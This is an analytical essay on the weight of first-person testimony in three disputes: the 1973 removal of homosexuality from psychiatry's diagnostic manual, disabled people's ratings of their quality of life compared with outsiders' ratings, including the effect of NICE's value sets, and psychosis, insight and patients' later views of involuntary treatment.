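Bayer also stresses that Spitzer wrote the definition after he had decided that homosexuality did not belong in the manual. People often correct a general rule after meeting a case it gets wrong, so this order doesn't by itself discredit the definition. It should be judged by whether it works for other conditions. Spitzer claimed that it fitted everything else in the manual, except perhaps a few other sexual deviations in mild form, but he didn't go through the entries to show it. According to Bayer, Spitzer recognised within a year that the reasoning was inadequate.

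### The board and the members

Drescher writes that the manual committee agreed with Spitzer. But Bayer reports that the committee never formally approved the proposal and that its chair described the committee as "completely divided". Zachar and Kendler add that Spitzer bypassed the committee because he did not expect to win there.

The association's research council then approved the deletion unanimously, mainly because it normally accepted the findings of its expert committees. This committee, however, had no experts on homosexuality and had not endorsed the finding. Louis Jolyon West, a strong supporter on the council, still believed that homosexuality usually came from a disturbance in how the personality matures, but Spitzer's definition allowed him to vote for deletion.

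On 15 December 1973, the board of trustees first approved the change by nine votes to four, with two abstentions. The trustees then altered the text to say that homosexuality "does not necessarily constitute" a disorder, and approved the final version by 13 votes to none, again with two abstentions. The next printing of the manual left out "necessarily". At the same meeting, the trustees approved the American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973), which deplored discrimination in jobs, housing and licensing.

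Socarides and Bieber had accused the association of giving in to political pressure. They collected more than 200 signatures, many at a meeting of psychoanalysts, and demanded a vote of the whole membership. Drescher points out that critics who complain that psychiatrists settled a scientific question by voting usually fail to mention that opponents of the decision asked for the vote. He also notes that members voted on whether they favoured or opposed the board's decision, not directly on whether homosexuality was a disorder.

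Schmeck (1974) reported the result in the *New York Times*: 5,854 members supported the board, 3,810 opposed it and 367 abstained. The board therefore had 58% of the votes cast. Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, gives the number of eligible voters as 17,910, which makes the turnout about 56%. Socarides therefore cannot be right in his later claim, which Zachar and Kendler repeat, that only a quarter of those eligible took part.

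Before the vote, every member had received a letter supporting the board, signed by all three candidates for the association's presidency. Spitzer and Gold had written it together, and the National Gay Task Force, where Gold now worked, had paid for the mailing. The letter mentioned none of this. In it, the signers warned that overturning a decision made by the profession's own committees would embarrass the profession, but they did not address whether homosexuality was a disorder. They said they had not known that the Task Force would leave out its own role. An inquiry later found that sending the letter without disclosing who had sponsored and paid for it was unwise, but that the signers had not acted unethically. It also rejected Socarides's claim that disclosure would have reversed the result. A reversal would have required more than a thousand of the board's supporters to switch sides.

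The 58% is a poor measure of what psychiatrists believed about homosexuality, because some members must have voted to protect the association's reputation or its procedures. The votes against are a poor measure too, since some may have been protests against the association's liberal new leaders.

### Removing one cause at a time

Bayer sees the decision as largely political because activists forced the issue and Spitzer's definition let psychiatrists present a compromise as a refinement of theory. Drescher calls gay activism the "most significant catalyst" but also credits the research and a younger generation of leaders. Zachar and Kendler think protest started the debate and psychiatrists ended it by accepting both the data and Spitzer's definition. They consider political competition between groups of experts a normal part of science, and compare the episode with astronomers' 2006 vote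 to stop calling Pluto a planet.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Without the protests, the diagnosis would probably have lasted several more years. Psychiatrists could have read Hooker's paper from 1957 onward, but the committee learned of much of the research only because activists brought it to them. The association was planning a new edition of the manual for 1978, which would have been the natural occasion for a change. The change could have taken even longer, since the World Health Organization kept its own diagnosis until 1990.

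But the verdict was already losing support inside the profession. Judd Marmor, a prominent psychoanalyst, had criticised it in print in 1965. In New England the psychiatrist Lawrence Hartmann asked a gay colleague, Richard Pillard, to draft a resolution to delete the diagnosis, and the regional branch adopted it in March 1973, before Spitzer had made up his mind. Hartmann knew about the protests, so his campaign wasn't independent of them, but it might have succeeded even if Spitzer's had failed.

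It is harder to imagine the protests succeeding without the research. Kameny offered plenty of anger and testimony in 1971, and the committee did nothing. After the board's decision, one psychiatrist complained that groups who "raise enough hell" could change anything, and asked whether schizophrenia would be next. Schizophrenia is still a diagnosis, although former patients have campaigned against psychiatric diagnoses for decades. The comparison is loose, because people diagnosed with schizophrenia have had less money and fewer allies in the profession. Still, it suggests that protest can make psychiatrists look at evidence but does little if the evidence doesn't persuade them.

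Chance mattered too. Alfred Freedman, the association's president in 1973, had won election as a reformer by three votes out of about 9,000, according to Psychiatric News' *Trailblazing Psychiatrist Leaves Legacy of Social Caring*. A more conservative president might have delayed the decision. Spitzer's definition was probably more important, because it won over people like West who did not accept the activists' view of themselves. Even with it, the trustees' first vote was only nine to four.

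Testimony is the hardest cause to leave out of the explanation, because the others depended on it. From's account of himself and his friends led to Hooker's study, and gay people's descriptions of what the diagnosis did to them were a large part of Silverstein's case. Spitzer had seen the research by February but proposed deletion only after he had talked with gay psychiatrists at a party in May. Zachar and Kendler report that he remembered seeing them as underdogs in pain whom he wanted to help. Their success as psychiatrists was evidence about whether they had a disorder, of the same kind as Hooker's 14 men, though his sympathy for them was not. Spitzer's views had already moved a long way before the party, so it probably affected the timing more than the outcome.

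Gay people had been saying for years that they were not ill, but few psychiatrists believed them, because the diagnosis itself was a reason to doubt them. Psychiatrists began to take their testimony seriously when it was backed by ratings from experts who did not know whom they were rating, or when it came from colleagues whose competence they could see for themselves. This fits the view that testimony should be tested in shared research better than the view that it should settle the question alone. Hooker used the clinicians' own test and experts, and nobody changed the threshold afterwards, as the researchers in the PACE trial did.

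The claim that psychiatrists corrected an error in 1973 therefore has support beyond the number of people who now agree. Psychiatrists had claimed that homosexuality always indicated severe disorder, and that was false. Whether it might be a disorder in otherwise healthy people was a separate question, which Spitzer came to think research could not answer. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, published in 1981, he argued that the real issue was a value judgment about heterosexuality.

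## Disability: whether those who live with a condition judge it better than outsiders

Disabled activists had a harder case to make than gay activists. Hooker could find gay men who were not severely disturbed, which refuted the claim that all of them were. But everyone in the 1970s agreed that a man with a broken neck could not walk. The activists disputed how bad his life was and how much of his hardship came from the injury.

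### Impairment and disability

In 1972 Paul Hunt, a disabled man who had spent years in a residential home, wrote to the *Guardian* calling for a new organisation controlled by disabled people. Baldwinson's *UPIAS* (2019) traces the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) to this letter. Many of its members lived in institutions and exchanged ideas through confidential circulars, as the sociologist Colin Barnes explains in *Implementing the social model*.

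Vic Finkelstein, another early member, had come to Britain in 1968 after going to prison in South Africa for working with the banned African National Congress. In *Reflections on the Social Model of Disability*, he recalls that even then he did not think of disability as oppression. He began to after joining British disability organisations in the early 1970s, when he noticed how much the restrictions on disabled people resembled apartheid. He had used a wheelchair for years by then, so his story fits Harding's remark that a standpoint is an achievement.

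UPIAS set out its position at a meeting with another group in November 1975 and published the discussion as *Fundamental Principles of Disability*. UPIAS held that disability is "something imposed on top of our impairments" by a society that needlessly isolates and excludes people. On this view, a person with paralysed legs has an impairment and is disabled by the steps at a cinema door. Most academics and officials at the time blamed the person's body for the whole problem. Mike Oliver, a disabled academic, later named the UPIAS account the social model of disability.

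The social model is a claim about what causes disability, so nobody can establish it just by living with an impairment. Part of it is easy to test, because a cinema can install a ramp and see whether more wheelchair users come. But a ramp doesn't relieve pain or exhaustion, and in the 1990s disabled writers such as Liz Crow complained that the model left too little room for these experiences.

In the United States, Ed Roberts and other disabled people in Berkeley opened a Center for Independent Living in 1972. They thought of independence as control over the help a person receives, so a man who needs someone to dress him can be independent if he hires the helper and decides when to get up. The next year Congress passed Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which banned discrimination against disabled people in programmes that receive federal money, but the government put off issuing the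 rules to enforce it. In April 1977 protesters occupied federal offices in several cities. More than a hundred of them stayed in the San Francisco office for over three weeks, and the government signed the rules.

A judge has since undone part of that victory. Federal rules under Section 504 had included provisions on integrating disabled people into the community since 1977, according to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026). On 23 September 2026, the judge struck these provisions from the health department's rule at the request of the Justice Department and three states, the disability rights organisation AAPD (2026) reported. The law itself and the rest of the rule still stand.

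Activists believed that the barriers disabled people faced rested on a verdict that a disabled life is a tragedy. On that view, a disabled person who wants to die is thinking clearly, while one who is content, or who refuses a cure, must be deceiving himself. The campaign group Not Dead Yet attacked this reasoning in a fact sheet compiled with the psychologist Carol Gill, *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999). In response to Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who helped patients to die, the fact sheet cites research in which 86% of people paralysed by injuries high in the spine rated their quality of life as average or better.

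### What emergency staff imagined

In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Gerhart and colleagues compared survivors' earlier ratings of their own lives with the expectations of emergency staff. At three American trauma centres, 153 nurses, technicians and doctors answered a survey that asked them to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 17% expected an average or better quality of life, and only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive. Of the 128 survivors, 92% were glad to be alive.

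The survivors' ratings leave out anyone who had died or would not answer, and those people may have been less happy. But this selection effect can't explain so large a gap. Even if half of all survivors had not answered, and all of those were sorry to be alive, 46% of the whole group would still have been glad. However, "average or better" is a low standard, and a person can be glad to be alive despite having lost a great deal.

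The staff's expectations could affect patients. In the same survey, 41% thought that attempts to resuscitate people with severe spinal injuries were too aggressive, and 28% thought that future quality of life should influence which treatments a patient gets. Gerhart and Corbet add that only 22% would want every intervention needed to keep them alive after such an injury. The staff's mistake is understandable, because they see patients in their worst hours and may never meet them again. But it could do the most harm in emergency care, where they work.

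*The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) gave the usual name to the gap between how disabled people and outsiders judge life with a disability. In interviews with 153 disabled people, 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Nearly half did not, which people who cite the paradox seldom mention. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded that a good quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on harmonious relations with other people.

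A more recent survey asked doctors about disabled people in general. For *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021), Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues sent questionnaires to a random sample of American doctors in seven specialties, and 714 replied, a response rate of 61%. Asked how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of people without, 82.4% answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse".

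The share of doctors who rated disabled people's lives as worse is a poor measure of prejudice, though many writers treat it as one. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, a 2025 review, says that disabled people rate their own lives the same as other people do or only slightly lower. If their ratings are slightly lower, the doctors who ticked "a little worse" were right, but the figure combines them with those who ticked "a lot worse". The question also covered every kind of disability, and the sample left out specialists in rehabilitation, who probably know disabled patients best. Gerhart and colleagues' survey is older and smaller, but it is better evidence of error because they asked both groups about the same injury.

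### Why the ratings differ

If outsiders are bad at predicting what living with a condition is like, we should believe the people who have it. If those people have adapted, their contentment is real but may be weak evidence about the condition. The two groups may also mostly agree but use the rating scale differently.

*It must be awful for them*, by Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, gives some support to the last explanation by showing that people's ratings of a condition are influenced by how their own health compares with it. A man in a wheelchair might call his life an eight out of ten because he is comparing it with the lives of other people in wheelchairs. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who use feeding tubes, disputes Albrecht and Devlieger's view that patients weigh good things against bad when they rate their lives. It argues that patients take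 the question to be about the good things that remain, and treat their impairments as facts of life. If so, an outsider who subtracts points for everything the patient has lost is answering a different question. But such differences can hardly explain why five times as many survivors said they were glad to be alive as emergency staff who said they would be.

There is better evidence that outsiders predict badly, including evidence that they underestimate how bad some conditions are. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, expected healthy people to underestimate conditions with no outward sign, and found that pain patients rated life with pain lower than people without pain did. In 2026, *Comparing Patient and Clinician Perceptions of Health-Related Quality of Life* reported that clinicians often missed the emotional and mental effects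 of complicated urinary infections. So outsiders seem to overestimate the harm of losses they can easily picture, such as being unable to walk, and underestimate harm that is harder to picture.

Outsiders may also be wrong about what matters most. In the Australian study *Assessing the relative importance of key quality of life dimensions*, disabled people generally ranked safety, self-care, control and independence above vision, hearing and mobility. A sighted person who closes her eyes to imagine blindness will notice only that she can't see, and won't learn whether a blind woman with a job and her own flat has control over her life.

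### Patients who have lived both ways

Someone who has had a condition and then lost it knows both states and should be an excellent judge of them. John Stuart Mill thought that only people who had known two pleasures could decide which was better. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the bowel out through the wall of the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can later reverse some colostomies and restore normal bowel function, so patients who have had a reversal come close to meeting Mill's requirement.

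*Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), a study by the psychologist Dylan Smith and colleagues, surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 patients, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed. It used the time trade-off method, which typically asks people to imagine ten years with a colostomy and say how many of those years they would give up to live the rest without it. Someone who would give up two years values life with a colostomy at 0.8. Answers in years leave less room for personal interpretation than points on a scale. Former patients gave much lower values than current patients, and about the same values as the public.

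This is hard to reconcile with the view that outsiders go wrong only because they lack experience, since former patients had the experience and still agreed with the outsiders. The explanation given in the study is that former patients may have forgotten what life with a colostomy was like and relied on a theory of what it must have been like. But they could equally have been right, and current patients could have talked themselves into contentment.

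There is another possibility, which comes from a later study by some of the same researchers. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Happily Hopeless* (2009), followed patients for six months after a colostomy or a similar operation on the small bowel. At the start, 41 had operations that surgeons could reverse and 30 had permanent ones. The patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7, and placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible for them) to 10 (the best). The averages changed as follows:

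| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Patients with permanent operations became more satisfied, while the ratings of those who could hope for a reversal fell slightly, a decline that could be due to chance. Both groups reported similar trouble with symptoms and found them more bothersome over time, so the permanent group's rise in satisfaction did not come simply from managing the bag better. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off adjusting to a loss while they think it may be temporary, or that they keep comparing their lives with the one they hope to get back.

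Only 19 patients with permanent colostomies and 14 with reversible ones supplied ratings at both the beginning and the end of the study. More of the permanent group had had cancer, and relief at surviving it could have raised their ratings, though the analysis allowed for the cause of the operation. Still, the results suggest another way to read the earlier study. Former patients all had reversible colostomies, and people with reversible colostomies may never adapt to them. Former patients might therefore accurately remember a bad time, even though many current patients accurately describe a better one.

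Adaptation to disability has limits too. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which some people's well-being declined for years after they became disabled. Life satisfaction tended to fall more steeply for people who became disabled when young or old than for those who became disabled in middle age.

### Barnes on adaptation

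The patients in *Happily Hopeless* whose condition was permanent look rather like Elster's fox, because they became content when nothing better was available. But they rated only their own lives, which doesn't show that they changed their minds about what they lacked, as the fox did about the grapes. Nobody asked whether they would turn down a working bowel, and most would probably have accepted one.

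The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks that what disabled people say about their lives shouldn't be discounted even if they have adapted to their disabilities. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she defends the view that physical disability makes a life different but doesn't by itself make it worse overall. It can bring real losses, she says, but so can being a man or being gay. She argues that everyone adjusts to the life they have, and people call the adjustment a distortion only when they already think the life is bad, so critics can't use adaptation to show that disability is bad.

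Barnes is right about the logic, but a critic can answer that there are other grounds for thinking disability bad, and that someone who regains a lost ability can tell us what it was worth. The former colostomy patients support this critic, since they regained normal bowel function and judged their old condition as harshly as outsiders did. Their evidence would be more persuasive if we knew that they remembered the condition correctly and had adapted to it.

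The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that if disability makes a life no worse, as Barnes holds, it is hard to explain why disabling someone is wrong or why we should spend money on preventing disability. Barnes replies that becoming disabled is painful and disruptive even if being disabled is not bad, and that it is wrong to make drastic changes to people without their consent. This reply works well for adults but less well for a fetus or newborn, who has no settled life to disrupt and cannot consent to anything. Barnes must either accept that causing disability in these cases is not wrong, which most people find incredible, or find another reason against it.

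The pain research gives Barnes some empirical support. If adaptation made disabled people's testimony worthless, it should have led people in chronic pain to call their pain tolerable, but they rated it as worse than outsiders did. People who live with these conditions at least distinguish between them, reporting that paralysis is better than outsiders think and that pain is worse.

Disabled people also disagree among themselves. The Reeve Foundation's *The Disability Paradox Explained* describes a film by a man with brittle bone disease who has struggled with depression and doubts that other disabled people are as happy as they say. It suggests that some may act cheerful in public to avoid being judged. That may be so, but it can't easily explain the colostomy results, because patients with reversible operations had the same reason to look cheerful.

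### A better study

*Happily Hopeless* nearly collected the evidence needed to show whether former patients misremember life with a colostomy. Surgeons reversed some patients' colostomies before the six months were over, but Smith and colleagues left out those patients' later ratings because their question required it. A larger study could keep following such patients and ask them to recall how satisfied they had been with the colostomy. If they recalled less satisfaction than they had reported at the time, they would be misremembering, and the public would be making the same mistake. If their memories matched their earlier reports, then former patients rate colostomies low because theirs really were worse to live with.

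Researchers could also ask patients before a planned operation how they expect to feel, and record their mood during ordinary days as well as their overall judgments. To find out whether refusing a cure is irrational, they would need to study people who could have had a safe cure, understood it and still refused. High satisfaction alone can't answer the question, since a person can enjoy her life and still want her sight back.

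Studies like these would leave out people who can't describe their lives. *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor*, a 2026 review of research on people with profound intellectual disabilities, points out that the World Health Organization's questionnaire relies on self-report and gives no guidance for people who can't provide it. A relative or carer then has to answer, and even someone who knows the person well may answer differently. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that adults with the condition rated their lives higher than the people who answered for them did. The review suggests that these adults may have had too few experiences to compare their lives with, and that carers may have judged by the standard of their own lives. The ratings fit both explanations equally well, so they don't justify dismissing what the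 adults said.

### Whose values set the price of a treatment

Health services must already choose between insiders' and outsiders' ratings when they decide which treatments to buy. NICE, which makes these decisions for England, measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0. Patients describe their health by ticking one of five levels for each of five things: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula called a value set then turns the ticks into a number. NICE's *Better data for better decisions* explains that the formula comes from asking members of the public to judge different states of health. So people who mostly don't have the condition decide how bad it is.

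*Disability, distress and delayed access to care in functional neurological disorder* studied patients at an Australian clinic with a disorder that causes symptoms such as seizures and weakness without visible damage to the nervous system. The patients ticked boxes about their symptoms, and 15.8% scored zero or less, which means that by the public's values their health was as bad as death or worse. In ticking the boxes, they were not saying that they would rather be dead.

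Low scores can help the people who get them, and the Australian study uses them to argue for spending more on the disorder. Suppose the public values a year with some condition at 0.6. Keeping a person with the condition alive for ten more years is then worth 6 QALYs, and a cure that lasts ten years is worth 4. If the public accepted the patients' view that a year with the condition is worth 0.8, saving the person's life would be worth 8 QALYs and the cure only 2. So when disabled people persuade others that their lives are good, they strengthen their claim to life-saving treatment but weaken their claim to treatment that would improve their condition.

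In England, NICE adopted a new value set for the EQ-5D health questionnaire on 27 August 2026, based on interviews with 1,200 British adults. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied it to the answers of 7,169 people in a national health survey. Their average score was 0.891, compared with 0.833 for the same answers under NICE's previous method. The new set deducts fewer points for milder problems, so treatments that remove those problems produce smaller gains.

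NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports the effect of the new value set on 39 past decisions about medicines. All 17 decisions on cancer medicines became more favourable, as did 7 of the 11 on medicines that prolong life in other conditions. All 11 decisions on medicines that improve life without prolonging it became less favourable, including ones for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE accepts that the change will probably have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people. It plans to brief its committees about this and lets them use other measures where the standard questionnaire works badly.

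*New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate*, a September 2026 announcement from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, describes a study that found no evidence that QALYs "inherently" disadvantage disabled people. This is compatible with NICE's findings, because the harm NICE expects comes from a particular set of values and falls on people whose treatments improve their lives without prolonging them. Using patients' own values would not necessarily help these people, since patients often rate life with their condition higher than the public does.

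## Psychosis: whether a condition can take away the ability to report on it

Psychosis, unlike a broken neck, might make someone a worse judge of whether they are glad to be alive. People in a psychotic state can firmly believe things that all the evidence contradicts, and many psychiatrists think the illness often stops them from recognising that they are ill. If that is right, the patients who most need treatment could be the most certain that they don't need it.

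Rai Waddingham, who later chaired the English Hearing Voices Network, had a breakdown at university. According to a 2021 feature in the New Statesman, she heard distressing voices, was convinced that hidden cameras were watching her, and believed that an alien might take over her body and make her kill people. A listener could have completely trusted her account of what she heard and how frightened she was without believing in the cameras. But most of the dispute between psychiatrists and former patients is about whether a person in her position can judge what treatment she needs.

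### Former patients organise

Between 1970 and 1972, former patients in North America founded groups such as the Insane Liberation Front in Portland, Oregon, and the Mental Patients' Liberation Front in Boston. *Activist Sources and the Survivor Movement* (Blayney, 2022) describes a Mental Patients Union, founded in London in 1973, that gave full membership only to patients and former patients. Many American groups came to exclude professionals because they had found that professionals soon took over. Members treated each other's anger at the mental health system as legitimate and refused to call it a symptom. Judi Chamberlin's *On Our Own* (1978) describes the early groups and argues for services run by patients.

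The Boston group also helped patients at Boston State Hospital hold weekly meetings about their rights. In 1975 seven patients there sued over forced medication, in Rogers v. Okin. The highest court in Massachusetts eventually held that, outside emergencies, detained patients may refuse antipsychotic drugs unless a judge finds them incompetent. The judge must then decide as the patient would if competent. Most patients whose refusals reached a hearing still had to take the drugs, and many activists lost faith in the courts. The hearings may have been a formality, or hospitals may have brought only their strongest cases.

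In the 1980s the movement split. The National Association of Psychiatric Survivors wanted to abolish all involuntary treatment, while groups that called themselves "consumers" accepted government money and tried to reform services from inside. The activist newsletter Dendron (1988) listed whether psychiatric force is ever right among the questions that had split national organisations. The reformers had some success. *Evolution of the Antipsychiatry Movement Into Mental Health Consumerism* credits a coalition of activists with a 1986 law that set up programmes in every American state to investigate the abuse of patients. Former patients and their families had to make up at least 60% of the programmes' oversight councils.

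Neither wing could claim to speak for patients in general. *From outsiders to insiders*, a 2011 history of the movement's influence on American policy, notes that most people who use specialist mental health services still call themselves patients.

### Patsy Hage's question

Patsy Hage began to hear voices at the age of eight, in a Dutch hospital where doctors were treating her for serious burns. As a young adult she had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and was in and out of hospital. Drugs silenced the voices only at doses that left her unbearably numb. Her psychiatrist, Marius Romme, told Khan (2021) in *These ideas have enabled people to be more accepting and open* that most people wanted to get rid of their voices, but Hage asked how she could cope with hers. The voices had wrecked her friendships and told her to cut herself, and she did not endorse them. She wanted Romme to accept that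 they were real to her and to start from there.

Romme had no answer, so the two of them went on a television talk show to find other people who heard voices. (The *New Statesman* dates the broadcast to 1987, and the psychologist Gail Hornstein to 1986.) About 450 people who heard voices got in touch, and around 150 of them said the voices did not bother them. Romme later said that psychiatrists never see the people without complaints. Contented gay men had stayed out of psychiatrists' offices for the same reason.

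Romme, Honig and colleagues (1992), in *Coping with Hearing Voices*, sent a questionnaire with 30 open questions to 450 of the people who had responded. They received 254 replies, of which 186 were usable. They excluded 13 people who may not have had true hallucinations, and of the remaining 173, 115 said they could not cope with their voices and 58 said they could. The answers described four ways of coping: distraction, ignoring the voices, listening to them selectively and setting limits on their influence. Those who could not cope tried distraction more often than those who could, and communicated selectively with their voices less often.

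Romme and colleagues report that 24% of those who coped were in psychiatric care, compared with 49% of those who did not. These percentages imply that about 70 people were in care, but the paper's abstract gives 97. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, so at least one of the figures is wrong or refers to a different group, and the size of the gap between those who coped and those who did not is uncertain.

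Some people in the survey had heard voices for years and managed without a psychiatrist. Like Hooker's study of gay men, the survey can therefore refute a claim about all cases. It can't be used to estimate how many voice-hearers cope, because everyone in it had volunteered after a television appeal. It gives much less support to the idea that voices are harmless, since two-thirds of respondents could not cope with them.

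The survey also doesn't show that coping is a matter of attitude. The people who could not cope heard more voices that gave orders, so they may have struggled because their voices were worse. *Patients and non-patients experiencing auditory hallucinations*, by Pennings, Romme and Buiks, found no differences in form between the voices heard by patients and by people who had never been patients, and concluded that people become patients only when the consequences are bad. But two voices can be alike in form even if one offers advice and the other demands that the hearer hurt herself.

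By 1995 Hage had two children and had persuaded her voices to wait until eight in the evening, but Romme told the *New Statesman* that the voices tormented her again after her divorce. She died in 2015, at 60, under Dutch laws that permit assisted dying for psychiatric suffering that doctors cannot relieve. Hers is a single case, so it can't show whether Romme's approach works.

### Testing the movement's methods

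The Hearing Voices Movement, which grew out of the television appeal, now has groups in more than 30 countries. *Emerging Perspectives From the Hearing Voices Movement* (Corstens, Longden and colleagues, 2014) sets out its main beliefs. Members think that voices usually make sense given what has happened to a person, that each hearer may explain them in her own way, and that accepting voices helps more than trying to suppress them. Accepting that someone hears a voice is different from agreeing with a delusion. The movement respects members who choose to take medication. Its relationship with conventional research has been uneasy, and Corstens and colleagues want to repair it by involving voice-hearers at every stage of research.

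Eleanor Longden, who hears voices herself, led a randomised trial of one of the movement's methods, reported in *A psychological intervention for engaging dialogically with auditory hallucinations (Talking With Voices)* (Longden, Corstens and colleagues, 2022). The therapist asks a voice questions directly, and the patient repeats its answers aloud. The aim is a more peaceful relationship between the patient and the voice.

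The trial recruited 50 adults with schizophrenia or a related diagnosis, 48 of whom were taking antipsychotic drugs. All 50 received their usual care, and 24 were also offered up to 26 sessions of the therapy. The trial mainly tested whether a larger one was feasible. It was, since 40 people stayed for the full six months and 21 of the 24 offered therapy attended at least eight sessions.

Patients who had the therapy came to see their voices as kinder, scoring 3.9 points better than the other patients on a questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.3). But their hallucinations did not decrease any faster. Hallucination ratings fell from 5.2 to 4.7 with the therapy and from 5.2 to 4.0 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial compared the groups on 20 measures, and only two of the confidence intervals excluded zero. One would be expected to do so by chance even if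 the therapy did nothing. These results justify no more than the larger trial that Longden and colleagues ask for.

A larger trial, AVATAR2, published in 2024, tested a related method from outside the movement. In avatar therapy, a therapist speaks through a computer-animated face that the patient has designed to match a voice they hear. Among the 345 participants, the therapy reduced distress from voices at 16 weeks, but the benefit was no longer statistically significant at 28 weeks. A longer version still reduced how often people heard voices at 28 weeks.

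Evidence on the movement's self-help groups is weaker. *Assessing the Impact and Effectiveness of Hearing Voices Network Self-Help Groups* (Branitsky, 2017) discusses a survey sent to 62 English groups, which drew 101 replies. Members particularly valued meeting other voice-hearers and getting support they could not find elsewhere. About a third found the group distressing at times but still thought it helped overall. Anyone the groups had not helped had probably left before the survey.

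Akouri-Shan, Leathem and colleagues interviewed 24 participants in online groups for American military veterans, before the groups began and again during their 16 weeks (*A qualitative analysis of experiences in veteran voices and visions groups*, September 2026). Many felt more connected to others and more accepting of their experiences. The study had no comparison group, and all 24 participants had prescriptions for antipsychotic drugs.

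None of these studies shows that the movement's methods can replace medication, and some members say they needed both. Andrew Grundy, a researcher who was in hospital with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia in 2007, credits the hearing voices approach with saving his life. He told the *New Statesman* that he needed clozapine, a powerful antipsychotic, before he was stable enough to start working with his voices.

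### Agreeing with the doctor

Psychiatrists can explain a patient's rejection of treatment as a lack of insight. To measure insight, clinicians typically ask patients whether they have an illness, whether their unusual experiences are part of it and whether they need treatment. Patients who say yes get higher scores. Curk and colleagues showed that on some scales, patients also get higher scores for taking the treatment.

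Findings about insight can look more informative than they are. In an Irish study, researchers interviewed 68 people a year after they were discharged from involuntary hospital stays. Those who scored higher on the Birchwood Insight Scale were more likely to say that their detention had been necessary. But one of the scale's eight statements is that the patient's stay in hospital was necessary, so part of the correlation comes from asking the same question twice.

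Patients may still lose insight, even though the scales are flawed. Someone who is wrong about hidden cameras can also be wrong about whether she is ill. But when a scale gives one combined score for noticing that a belief is false and agreeing to take tablets, we can't tell from the score which of the two a patient has failed to do.

Tests of decision-making capacity are meant to avoid this problem by looking at how patients use information, whatever they decide. The best-known evidence is the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum published in 1995. They compared hospital patients who had schizophrenia, depression or heart disease with people in the community, testing whether each person could understand information about a treatment, reason about the options and appreciate that the information applied to them. The patients with schizophrenia did worst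 on average, but nearly half of them performed adequately on every measure, as did about three-quarters of those with depression.

So a diagnosis of schizophrenia, or simply being in hospital, is some reason to check a patient's capacity but a poor substitute for checking it. *Capacity in vacuo*, an audit of capacity assessments, cites research in which about 60% of psychiatric inpatients lacked the capacity to consent to treatment, compared with about 40% of general medical inpatients. Few people would conclude from the 40% figure that medical patients in general can't be believed.

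The test of appreciation can still make a finding of capacity depend on agreeing with the doctor. In *Decision-making capacity for treatment in psychiatric and medical in-patients*, Owen, Szmukler and colleagues (2013) expect conditions such as dementia to affect mostly understanding. A man with psychosis, however, may understand everything his doctor tells him about schizophrenia but deny that any of it is true of him. An assessor who says that he fails to appreciate his situation is assuming that the diagnosis is right.

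The assessor can do better by asking the patient why he refuses the drug. He might say that it gave him tremors last time and that he recovered from an earlier episode without it. Other people can check both claims, and he could be right. Or he might say that the doctor is an impostor who wants to poison him. His refusal then depends on a false belief, and he might well accept the drug if he stopped believing this. A scale that records only whether he accepts treatment would give both answers the same low score.

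### What patients say afterwards

If psychosis impairs people's judgment about treatment, many should change their minds when they recover. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone argued that some forced treatment was justified because the patient would later be grateful. He called this the "thank-you theory".

The largest English study of this question followed 1,570 people whom 22 hospitals had detained between 2003 and 2005. A year later, researchers asked 396 of them to rate their detention from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). 40% chose a number above the neutral midpoint of 5, and the other 60% include people who chose 5 itself. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed answers to the same question from 1,353 patients in ten European countries. After three months, 62.6% approved.

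Approval may decline with time. In the Irish study, 72% of patients at first said their detention had been necessary, but 60% said so a year after discharge. A third had changed their minds, mostly against the detention. The English and European figures also differ because they come from different countries and because 11% of the European patients were still in hospital when they answered.

Missing answers are a bigger problem. Only a quarter of the people in the English study gave their views at one year. The true figure could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the others approved, to about 85%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the researchers suspected that the true figure was below 40%.

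McLaughlin and colleagues found that patients who had been medicated by force were less likely than other patients to approve of their admission (57.7% against 64.6%), and the difference remained after adjusting for symptoms and diagnosis. In interviews by Katsakou and her co-authors, patients who thought their detention was right said they had been unable to see that they needed help. Those who thought it was wrong said that something less coercive would have worked. A third group believed they had needed treatment but thought a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough. A single question about whether the detention was right can't distinguish these views.

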